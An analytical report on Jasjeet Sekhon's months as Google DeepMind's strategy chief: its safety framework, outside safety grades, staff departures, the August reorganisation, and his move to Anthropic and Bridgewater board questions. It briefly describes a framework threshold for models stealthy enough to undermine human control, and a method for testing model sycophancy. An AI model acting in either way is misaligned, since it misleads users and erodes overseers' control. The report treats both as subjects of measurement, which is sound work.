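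Version 3.1 introduced two tracked capability levels, which cover harm that is significant but not severe. One is for weapons such as biological ones. The other is for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that Google can't rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. Google periodically assesses the risks of models at this second level, including the risks of using them internally. Version 3.1 also raised security for the three misuse risks from level 2 to "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

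*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, calls these changes a meaningful improvement. The reviewer also finds the stealth threshold vague, with no indication of which tests would show that a model had reached it. Neither the framework nor the review mentions Sekhon, who was appointed only a month before the new version.

### Who decides, and compared with what

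The new version's section on governance is a single paragraph. Google writes that it has allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" but doesn't name an office or person. The GovAI reviewer points out that this leaves open who can block a release and what happens when teams disagree. Google says it may involve outside experts "as needed", but it doesn't commit to an outside audit.

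The framework also lets Google consider its competitors' models. If a rival has already released a model that is equally capable and less well protected, Google may decide that its own release adds little risk. This makes sense for a single release, because an attacker will choose whichever model refuses least. It works badly if every lab does it, since each release then gives the next lab a reason to lower its own safety standards. Google didn't present this rule as new in its list of changes for April, so it probably applied in March too.

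Google writes that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt similar ones. This is a serious argument, since it is hard to see how one lab could stop an attacker who can use another lab's model. But it also weakens Sekhon's claim, because if safety depends on the least careful lab at the frontier, being the best-placed lab matters less than he implied.

Having a framework didn't set DeepMind apart either. It was the third frontier company to adopt one, in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the research group METR from when version 3.0 was current, lists twelve developers with such policies.

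### The outside grades

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety about twice a year in its *AI Safety Index*. In the table, the first grade is from the December 2025 edition, the closest in date to Sekhon's statement, and the second is from the July 2026 edition, the newest as of early December 2026.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B → C+ | B → C+ | C+ → C+ |
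| Current harms | C+ → B− | C− → C | C → C |
| Safety frameworks | C+ → B− | C+ → C+ | C+ → C |
| Existential safety | D → D+ | D → D+ | D → D |
| Governance and accountability | B− → B | C+ → C | C− → C− |
| Information sharing | A− → B+ | B → B− | C → B− |
| **Overall grade** | C+ → C+ | C+ → C | C → C |
| **Overall score** | 2.67 → 2.66 | 2.31 → 2.28 | 2.08 → 2.01 |

For the December edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 35 indicators from company documents, press reports, test results and a survey of the companies. Eight experts then graded each company in the six domains, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, averaged the experts' grades in each domain and then averaged the domain scores.

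The overall letters appear to round down, which makes small changes look bigger than they are. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points. (The text of the July edition still gives OpenAI a C+, but its table has a C, which fits the score.)

The grades are low because the panel uses absolute standards, so a lab with a D could still be the "best positioned" of the group. One panel member, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wants proof that companies can keep the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million. In July the reviewers found that none of the three leading labs had an explicit strategy for existential safety, the domain that covers control of AI at least as capable as people. They put the three ahead of other companies in that domain only because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

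DeepMind ranked last of the three labs in both editions, and in July 2025, when it scored 1.76. But in December the panel gave all three labs the same grade for safety frameworks and the same grade for existential safety, the two domains closest to Sekhon's claim. DeepMind's lower overall score came from the other four domains. By July 2026, Anthropic led in safety frameworks and tied with OpenAI for the lead in existential safety, while DeepMind was behind both rivals in both domains.

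The July reviewers had specific criticisms of each leading lab:

- **Anthropic** had the most detailed framework and published how it wants its models to behave. But it had weakened its promise to pause development on its own if safeguards fell behind, and one reviewer thought this had undermined frameworks across the industry.
- **OpenAI** tested for the broadest range of risks. However, its leaders could override its safety advisory group, and outside testers finished their work only after OpenAI's staff had been using a model widely for some time.
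- **Google DeepMind** earned credit for marking AI-made content so that people can detect it, and for tying its thresholds to RAND's security levels. The reviewers couldn't tell which internal body could stop a release without the executives' agreement, and said it had in effect dropped an earlier pledge to pause.

Meta had weakened a similar pledge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the index as a sign that the labs' voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it.

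### What an index can measure

The institute can check whether a company has published a framework, whom it lets test its models and how it treats whistleblowers. It can't tell how well a company guards its model weights, and it has to assume official reports are true. It acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor safety work from good work that a company keeps private.

This affects the size of Anthropic's lead, because information sharing counts for a sixth of the score and was Anthropic's best domain. If the December letter grades are converted back to numbers, Anthropic leads DeepMind by about 0.6 points, or 0.4 without information sharing. The order of the three labs is the same either way.

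Two of the ten indicators in that domain measure cooperation or agreement with the institute. One records whether a company completed the institute's survey. The other records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement that the institute organised, though a careful company could refuse to sign it. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

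The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can only roughly estimate the margin of error. If four reviewers graded each domain, and one of them marked DeepMind a full letter below OpenAI in every domain while the others graded the two equally, the gap between the companies would be 0.25. The actual gap in December was 0.23, so a single strict reviewer could account for it. Anthropic's lead of 0.59 over DeepMind would take more than two such reviewers. DeepMind's drop of 0.07 between the editions may also mean very little, because two reviewers left the panel, one joined, and the institute added two indicators.

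Some researchers test how models behave instead of assessing companies' documents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a project that found large differences in how leading models behave when they act as agents. Such tests don't depend on what a company chooses to publish, but they cover existing models and may not predict how a lab would handle AGI.

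### The Gemini 2.5 Pro documents

In March 2025, a year before Sekhon's appointment, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document describing a model and its safety test results. Within days, anyone with a free account could use the model. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune (2025) that Google had promised such reports twice, first to the Biden administration in 2023 and then under a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google had also signed commitments that included public transparency.

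Google defended itself by saying the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that the company had already tested the model for safety and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. In a statement to Fortune, Google did not say whether the British or American government's AI safety institute had tested the model, though the British institute had tested earlier versions of Gemini. Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release.

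Calling the model "experimental" is a weak excuse for the missing safety report, since the general public could already use the model and the risk depends on who has access. But the delay was short, and the missing report doesn't prove that Google had skipped the tests. The episode is better evidence about Google's priorities, because the product was ready for the public before the report was.

Google had improved by the time Sekhon was hired. It published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* in November 2025, the same month it released the model. The October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon is more than 90 pages long and has sections on independent testing for weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation. But the framework still doesn't commit Google to publishing a report. It states only that Google aims to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses a serious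 risk that safeguards haven't dealt with.

### How far the evidence went in March 2026

The public evidence supported Sekhon's claim if he was thinking mainly of money and research experience. DeepMind had a richer parent company than Anthropic or OpenAI and a research record as long as anyone's. The evidence did not show that its safety practice was better. DeepMind was level with both rivals on the index's two most relevant domains and behind both on the other four combined.

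The claim was therefore a defensible bet that resources would matter more than the differences in practice. Sekhon may also have known things the public didn't, since he had presumably discussed the job with Hassabis at length. But people seldom announce a new job by saying a competitor is safer, so his statement adds little to the evidence.

His confidence may have rested largely on Hassabis. The framework doesn't say who can stop a release, which leaves much to the judgement of whoever runs the company. Hassabis stopped running it in August 2026.

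## Google DeepMind during Sekhon's tenure

Sekhon's months at DeepMind were difficult for the company. Its next flagship model ran late, well-known researchers left for rivals, and in August Hassabis gave up the chief executive's job. Sekhon hardly appears in accounts of these events. No talk, interview, research paper or policy document from his time there seems to be public, so outsiders can only infer his part from what was happening at the company.

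### A late model and a military contract

Google took the lead with Gemini 3 in November 2025, but Anthropic and OpenAI soon overtook it. In April 2026, a few weeks after Hassabis announced Sekhon's appointment, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees that DeepMind had to move faster. Anthropic was then previewing its powerful Mythos model. Kenrick Cai reported this account for Reuters in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, drawing on interviews with seven people familiar with Gemini's development.

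Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro at its I/O conference in May and promised to release it in June. It missed that deadline and another in mid-July, according to Fortune's Beatrice Nolan (2026) in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Nolan counts three missed deadlines but dates only these two. The model was still in testing in August. The strongest model Google had released by then, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs on an index of overall performance from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

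The main weakness was coding. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that the mistake dated to the summer of 2025, when Google concentrated on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while its rivals worked on coding and agents. Two of Cai's sources said that a shortage of computing power and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left coding short of resources. The two explanations are compatible, and both describe problems that Sekhon inherited. There is no evidence of whether he helped allocate the computing power.

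Also in April, Google signed a contract that lets the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, some of them senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider, because they feared the military would use the models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon made similar deals. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on those two uses, and the Pentagon ordered the military to stop using the company's products.

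In May, some of DeepMind's London staff began campaigning for union recognition. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's AI safety team for more than two years, resigned over the contract in June after months of internal lobbying failed. Policy was part of Sekhon's brief, so he may have had a say in how DeepMind handled the dispute, though talks with the Pentagon had probably begun before he arrived. He has not said publicly what he thought of the contract.

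### The departures of June

In June, Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, announced that he was leaving for OpenAI. He had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and less than two years earlier Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring him back from the start-up Character.AI. John Jumper announced his move to Anthropic a day later, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Jumper and Hassabis had shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him to Anthropic. David Silver, a leading reinforcement learning researcher at DeepMind for almost 13 years, had left earlier that year to start his own company, Ineffable Intelligence.

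Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 7% on the Monday after Shazeer and Jumper announced their moves. That week Hassabis told an audience at the Cannes Lions festival that Google had "by far the biggest and broadest research bench" of any lab, according to Semafor's *DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis says Google's still winning AI talent*. He may well have been right about the size, but a large staff only partly makes up for losing people who had led Google's most important projects.

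The employees who spoke to Nolan attributed the exits partly to better pay at rivals and researchers' frustration at being behind. Some wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Others were worn out, including one engineer who described working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Google paid some staff large retention bonuses.

The Next Web suggested that pay might not be the problem, since Google had already spent billions on Shazeer. But even a rich researcher can expect shares in a fast-growing private company to be worth more than anything Google offers.

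### The change of 5 August

Pichai and Hassabis announced the reorganisation in memos on 5 August. Hassabis became chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and remained chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took over running DeepMind as senior vice president. The reorganisation eliminated the job of DeepMind chief executive, which some employees saw as a further loss of independence, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

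Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, left the same day after 27 years at Google. He and three colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, were starting Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Dean and Vinyals had been Gemini's original technical co-leads, and Shazeer had already left, so three of the model's leaders had departed in under two months.

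Dean left on relatively good terms for a move to a competitor. Nolan (2026) reported that afternoon, in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, that Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply it with cloud computing. Alphabet's shares were down about 5% when she wrote, and Reuters later reported a 4% fall for the day. A Google spokesperson told Axios that Dean's exit and Hassabis's change of job were unrelated.

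### Why Google made the change

According to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*, Pichai wrote that Hassabis had been "spending a lot of his time engaging externally" and that the two had long discussed a role devoted to AGI. 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026) quotes Hassabis telling staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time for "the big picture". Neither Pichai nor Hassabis attributed the leadership change to the model's delay.

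Employees were less polite about Hassabis. A former DeepMind worker told Nolan that he was "known but not seen", and an engineer had never noticed him walking around the Gemini area, where Brin was regularly present. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited California. Nolan's account of life inside the lab relies on three current employees and one former employee, all anonymous. Unhappy employees are probably more willing to talk to a reporter, so these sources' view of Hassabis may not be typical.

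The model's delay makes more sense as a reason for Google to concentrate authority than as a direct reason for changing Hassabis's job. Five of Cai's sources said that Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing Gemini's development for more than a year, and Google is unlikely to have promoted him if it wanted to punish the person responsible for the delay. Gemini's leaders had disagreed about resources, and Google now gave one person the final say on major decisions at DeepMind. Senior people in the cloud business also expected fewer arguments with DeepMind over Google's limited supply of AI chips.

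The Information argued that the news "doesn't mean much", because Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day. This seems right about Gemini, since two of Cai's sources said that Hassabis had handed its management to his deputies soon after the project started in 2023.

On 6 August, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that several nontechnical teams were moving out of DeepMind and into Google's corporate structure. A Google spokesperson assured Nolan that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy, and that much of the leadership would stay in London. Google could keep that promise and still take over much of the work that supports the research.

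### Google's account of its momentum

Pichai presented the reorganisation as a step forward for a company that was doing well. He cited strong demand for Gemini from developers and businesses, advances in robotics, and more than 950 million monthly users of the Gemini app, according to *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI. Hassabis wrote that Google was the only company with "the full stack", from data centres and cloud services to AI models and the apps that use them. But Pichai conceded that "we have to accelerate all this work".

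The user figure measures Google's reach more than the quality of its models, because Google can offer Gemini to people who already use its other products. Micah Hill-Smith, the chief executive of Artificial Analysis, thought Google could do very well in AI without the best model, thanks to its chips, cloud business and apps. OpenAI and Anthropic depend far more on their models than Google does.

This is a good argument about Google's profits, but only part of it supports Sekhon's claim that DeepMind was best placed to develop AGI. Having its own chips helps a lab train larger models. A popular app helps pay for those models, but it doesn't make up for losing the people who know how to build them.

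### What the hiring data show

On 27 August, Fortune published figures that help to put the departures in proportion. They come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It used public information compiled that month and left out managers, executives and nontechnical staff, so it would not have counted Sekhon. Zeki may also have missed people who have little public information about their jobs. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported these results:

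| Company | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Arrivals for each departure |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 27% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 97% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Anthropic | 152% | 22 (2025) |

The growth rates presumably start in 2022, as does Zeki's figure of 23% for the whole sector. DeepMind was therefore growing slightly faster than the sector average, and was slow only compared with its two closest rivals.

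Those rivals started much smaller, which makes fast growth easier. A small start can explain one spectacular year, but it is a poor explanation for several in a row, because growth compounds. Suppose DeepMind had begun with 2,000 researchers and engineers and Anthropic with 100 (both numbers are invented). In the first year, DeepMind would have added 540 people and Anthropic only 152. In the fourth, DeepMind would have added about 1,100 and Anthropic about 2,400, and Anthropic would have overtaken DeepMind in size during the fifth.

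DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. This looks like an exodus, but the ratio also depends on how fast a company is growing. If staff numbers grow at a yearly rate *g* and a share *d* of the staff leaves each year, then

$$\frac{\text{arrivals}}{\text{departures}} = \frac{g+d}{d} = 1 + \frac{g}{d}$$

If 10% of staff leave each year, a company that grows by 110% has a ratio of 12, and one that grows by 10% has a ratio of 2. DeepMind's ratio could therefore have fallen this far even if the share of staff leaving each year didn't increase. Nolan doesn't give that share, so it's unclear whether it rose. The comparison with the other labs is also uneven, because their ratios are for 2025.

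Specialists in LLMs and multimodal systems, which also handle images or sound, made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind in the previous twelve months and 15.6% of those who joined. Nolan calls this a net loss, but the number of these specialists probably rose, even if their share of the staff fell. If two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind gained about 31 of them and lost about 19 for every 100 people who left. The data don't measure whether the newcomers were as good as the people they replaced, and a new hire is unlikely to make up for the loss of Shazeer.

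The clearest sign of DeepMind's decline was in its home region of Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where its share of research and engineering hires fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Some of that fall was inevitable once other labs started hiring there, but it meant researchers had many more alternatives to DeepMind. Of the people who left DeepMind in the latest twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

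Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, linked the losses partly to stricter rules on publishing research. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepMind was holding back some generative AI papers for six months so that competitors couldn't use them. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, but "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Both complaints concern the balance between research and commerce, which Hassabis had named as part of Sekhon's brief. The stricter rules were in place before Sekhon arrived, and it isn't clear that he tried to change them.

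### Who set strategy after August

Hassabis had hired Sekhon to partner with him on strategy, but after 5 August Hassabis no longer made the final decisions on it. Kavukcuoglu made the major decisions at DeepMind and reported to Pichai. Hassabis would work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters" and advise Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders, according to 9to5Google. Brin had no executive title, but one of Cai's sources said he used his influence as co-founder to direct resources to projects such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help.

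Sekhon's influence may have been limited from the start. Kavukcuoglu oversaw Gemini and was already DeepMind's main contact with Google Cloud, so he controlled much of the research and commercial work that Sekhon's strategy was supposed to cover. One engineer told Nolan that the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A strategist who relied on Hassabis's authority would have found it hard to influence Gemini even before the reorganisation.

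Neither company has said whether Sekhon reported to Hassabis or Kavukcuoglu after August. He or his staff may instead have joined Google's corporate structure with the nontechnical teams, but Cai's sources didn't name those teams. Sekhon seems to have kept his title. Yicai's *谷歌DeepMind首席战略官Jasjeet Sekhon加入Anthropic* (2026), a news brief on his November exit, still calls him chief strategy officer, though reporters often copy titles from earlier coverage.

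Other people publicly represented work close to Sekhon's. Curi (2026) reports in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* that Google opened the DeepMind Institute on 16 September, led by Shane Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president. The institute's first essays covered subjects such as economic policy for AGI, which falls within the policy side of Sekhon's job. DeepMind also had a vice president of AI technical strategy, Kareem Ayoub. HumanX's conference profile from that month, *Kareem Ayoub*, describes his work as aligning AI development with business objectives, which is close to what Hassabis had asked Sekhon to do.

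Sekhon may have influenced decisions about computing power, hiring or the reorganisation without anyone outside Google hearing of it. Strategy officers mostly write for their own executives, and a company has good reasons to keep such papers private, especially when it is behind its competitors. Eight months is also a short time to change the direction of a company whose model plans and spending were largely in place when he arrived.

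## The move to Anthropic and the Bridgewater board seat

On 16 November 2026, Sekhon announced on X that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. He wrote that he wanted to get Anthropic's Claude models to practise and hold to epistemic rigour (roughly, care about what to believe and how firmly). An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the hire, according to *谷歌DeepMind战略主管Jasjeet Sekhon跳槽加入Anthropic* (2026), a brief report by the Chinese financial news service Cailianshe (财联社).

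### What he announced

Yicai, Jiemian News and Cailianshe published the news within about 20 minutes of one another on 17 November. Their Chinese versions of his sentence about Claude are almost identical, which is unlikely if each outlet translated it separately. The outlets probably shared a source, so their agreement adds little evidence. Yicai and Jiemian News wrote that he had already joined Anthropic, but Cailianshe wrote that he was going to.

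None of the three gives his new title or a reason for the move, and none quotes Google or names a successor at DeepMind. CRN reported that in March he had told his LinkedIn followers that DeepMind was the lab best placed to develop AGI safely. He doesn't seem to have said publicly whether he changed his mind.

He could have had other reasons. Hassabis, whom he had joined DeepMind to advise, stopped running it in August. Money may also have been a reason. Anthropic's shares began trading three days after his post, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But someone who joins days before a listing usually gets shares at close to the listing price,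 so he probably missed most of the gain that earlier recruits made. The only attraction he mentioned was the work itself, which sounds closer to his research than to corporate strategy.

### What epistemic rigour could mean in a model

The reports don't explain how Sekhon or Anthropic would measure epistemic rigour. Researchers can test at least part of it by checking whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, whether it responds "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, and whether it changes a correct answer when a user disputes it.

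To test confidence, they ask for a probability with each answer, group the answers by that probability and compare it with the share that were right. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\right|$$

Here *b* is a group, *n* is the number of answers in it and *N* is the total. Suppose a model is 90% sure of 100 answers and gets 80 right, and is 60% sure of another 100 and gets 50 right. Both gaps are ten points, so the error is 0.10. A model that gave the same answers with 65% confidence in each would have an error of zero, because 130 of the 200 are right. It would be less useful, like a forecaster who predicts the same chance of rain every day, and its Brier score would be worse (0.2275 against 0.215).

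Testing for ignorance requires marking that makes guesses costly. A tester can give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", and deduct *c* points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, it should answer only when

$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If the deduction for a wrong answer is three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. The tester also has to count the questions that the model declined but could have answered, because a model that declines every question never loses a point.

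Sycophancy means giving way to the user. A tester can ask each question neutrally, then ask it again with a user who insists on a wrong answer and offers no evidence. If the model gets 160 of 200 questions right the first time and 120 the second, the pressure has lowered its accuracy by 20 percentage points. A third version should include a user with good evidence that the model's first answer was wrong, to catch a model that passes the second test only because it never changes its answer.

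The sycophancy test resembles Sekhon's academic work, although he has not drawn the connection himself. The user's pressure is a treatment, but researchers can observe both potential outcomes by running the model with and without it. They can repeat each run to average out the model's randomness, so they have little need for matching or the X-learner. Those methods could be more useful with records of real conversations, where users who argue may also be asking harder questions.

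The link to forecasting is also an inference. The AIA Forecaster's designers couldn't retrain o3 to make less cautious forecasts, so they corrected the forecasts afterwards. At Anthropic, Sekhon may be able to work on model training.

### Whether he is still on Bridgewater's board

It is unclear whether Sekhon kept his seat on Bridgewater's board when he moved to Anthropic. Bridgewater's June profile lists him as both a director and DeepMind's chief strategy officer, so it predates the move. The Chinese reports don't mention the board, and neither Bridgewater nor Anthropic seems to have announced a change.

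There is some reason to think he stayed on the board. Bridgewater gave him the seat when he was leaving for an AI lab, so it did not think such a job ruled him out. He was also not the first director to hold a job at an AI company. Jason Warner, the co-founder and chief executive of Poolside, joined the board in January 2024, according to Bridgewater's *Jason Warner*. But Anthropic may have stricter rules than Google about outside posts, and it has closer ties to Bridgewater than most AI companies do.

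### Bridgewater's shares in Google and its suppliers

Large investment managers in the United States must list most of their American shares every quarter on a form called a 13F. Bridgewater filed its list for 30 September on 16 November, the day Sekhon announced his move. The timing was almost certainly a coincidence, because the 45-day deadline fell on a Saturday and so moved to Monday, 16 November.

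Bridgewater reported 974 positions totaling $23.0 billion, according to Agent402's *Bridgewater Associates 13F holdings*. Six of the ten largest, worth about $2.3 billion together, were in companies that make chips or chip-making equipment, including Nvidia ($614 million) and Broadcom ($462 million). Much of the demand for these products comes from AI developers, so a frontier lab's private plans could affect the companies' share prices.

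Alphabet was a much smaller holding. Bridgewater sold 862,000 Class A shares during the quarter and kept about 460,000, according to Bloomberg's analysis of the filing, cited by 杨 (2026) in *桥水三季度转向AI硬件与能源*. The holding's value fell by about $314 million, from $472.5 million at the end of June, according to HoldingsIntel's *Position history for Bridgewater Associates, LP's holdings in ALPHABET INC*, to about $158 million, or 0.7% of the reported portfolio. Bridgewater may also have kept some of Alphabet's non-voting Class C shares. It owned 387,002 of them, worth $111 million, at the end of March, according to HoldingsIntel.

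Bridgewater sold about two-thirds of its Class A shares in a quarter when one of its directors worked at DeepMind and the lab's flagship model was late. Bridgewater was selling many other shares too, which makes the sale look less suspicious.

| Holding | Shares sold, July to September 2026 | Shares left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet Class A | 862,000 | 460,000 | 65% |
| Amazon | 1,055,000 | 971,000 | 52% |
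| iShares S&P 500 fund | 1,494,000 | 1,508,000 | 50% |
| SPDR S&P 500 fund | 1,917,000 | 3,403,000 | 36% |
| Nvidia | 1,178,000 | 2,688,000 | 30% |

Bridgewater cut Alphabet the most of the five, but cuts of this size were normal for the firm. It had reduced the same holding by 53% and 40% in the last two quarters of 2025, before DeepMind hired Sekhon, and increased it by 26% in the quarter of his appointment. It also cut its Microsoft stake, according to IBTimes UK's *Ray Dalio's Bridgewater Associates Drastically Cuts Mag 7 Holdings in Q3* (2026). Google had publicly promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, so anyone could tell it was late without inside information. The sale is therefore not evidence that anyone at Bridgewater used information from Sekhon.

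The filing also can't show Bridgewater's overall bets, because it omits cash, most foreign holdings and short positions, which make money when a price falls. Beren (2026), in *Billionaire Ray Dalio's Bridgewater Keeps 16% of Its $23 Billion Stock Portfolio*, warns that people who copy individual sales miss the hedges behind them. A fund might own $158 million of Alphabet shares and have a larger bet against them.

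### Bridgewater's ties to Anthropic

Anthropic was a private company until 19 November, so Bridgewater had little opportunity to trade its shares. Now Bridgewater can buy them or bet against them. If Sekhon is still a director, the possible conflict became more serious when the shares began trading publicly, three days after he announced his move. Bridgewater's next 13F, due in mid-February 2027, should show whether it owned Anthropic shares at the end of December, but not whether it had bet against them.

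Bridgewater also uses Anthropic's models. Basak reported in 2024 that the AIA fund would include them, and AIA Labs used Claude Opus 4.7 in its November 2026 paper on consistent forecasts. The amount Bridgewater pays for them isn't public. Its board approves budgets, so a director who worked for Anthropic could be voting on money for his employer.

The two firms also compete in a small way. AIA Labs has argued that specialised models can do some financial tasks better and more cheaply than leading general models, the kind Anthropic sells. As a Bridgewater director, Sekhon might learn which tasks the firm plans to move to specialised models, and as an Anthropic employee he might learn of a coming product that would make that effort pointless. He would have to keep each company's plans from the other.

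Jensen's tie to the AI companies is older and more direct. He told Basak that he had put his own money into OpenAI's first funding round and was later one of the first investors in Anthropic. He hasn't publicly disclosed how much he invested or whether he still holds the stakes. If he does, he has a personal interest in two leading AI companies while managing funds that can trade shares in their rivals and suppliers. Sekhon never had investing duties, so Jensen's investments are probably the more important conflict for clients to understand.

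### What the rules require

A director of an ordinary American company owes it a duty of loyalty. He must disclose any personal interest in a decision to the other directors, and he normally stays out of the vote. He also may not use the company's confidential information for personal gain. Under these rules, if Bridgewater's board discussed a large contract with Anthropic, Sekhon would have to disclose his job and would be wise to leave the room. But Bridgewater's operating company is a partnership, and partnership agreements can change these duties, so outsiders don't know the exact terms.

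The main American rule on insider trading, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, covers information that is not public and is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Trading on such information is illegal if it breaks a duty of trust, such as an employee's duty to an employer. People who pass the information on for a personal benefit can be liable even if they never trade. Those who trade on the tip can be liable if they knew, or should have known, that the tip broke a duty.

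For example, an Anthropic employee might learn that the company is about to halve its orders from a chip maker. If he told a fund manager in return for a favour, and the manager sold the chip maker's shares, both could be liable, even though the shares weren't in Anthropic.

Bridgewater has further duties as an investment adviser under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. It has to put its clients' interests first, and either remove conflicts or disclose them fully enough for clients to give informed consent. It also has to maintain and enforce written policies to prevent the misuse of inside information. Regulators can penalise a firm for weak policies even if nobody made an illegal trade.

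Advisers must also have a code of ethics. Staff with access to private information about clients' trades have to report their own holdings and transactions, and need approval before they buy shares in an initial public offering. At a firm whose main business is investment advice, the rule presumes that directors have this access, so it would normally cover Jensen, and Sekhon while he was on the board.

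Many firms keep a restricted list of companies whose shares they won't trade while someone at the firm has inside information. Bridgewater could easily put Anthropic on such a list. Listing every company that a frontier lab's plans could affect would be much harder, because the list would include chip companies that are among Bridgewater's largest holdings. Keeping Sekhon out of investment discussions would be more practical. This is easier with a board member than with someone in an investing job, because Bridgewater's board does not pick investments.

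### What the companies disclosed

Neither Hassabis, in the announcement that Business Today quoted, nor Bridgewater, in its June profile, described safeguards for the board seat, such as a promise that Sekhon would stay out of decisions about Google. Bridgewater and Anthropic don't seem to have published any for his new job either. Safeguards may still exist, because Bridgewater has to have policies on inside information whether or not it publicises them, and companies rarely announce the restrictions on one director. None of the coverage of his appointment, board seat or departure reports wrongdoing by Sekhon or the companies.
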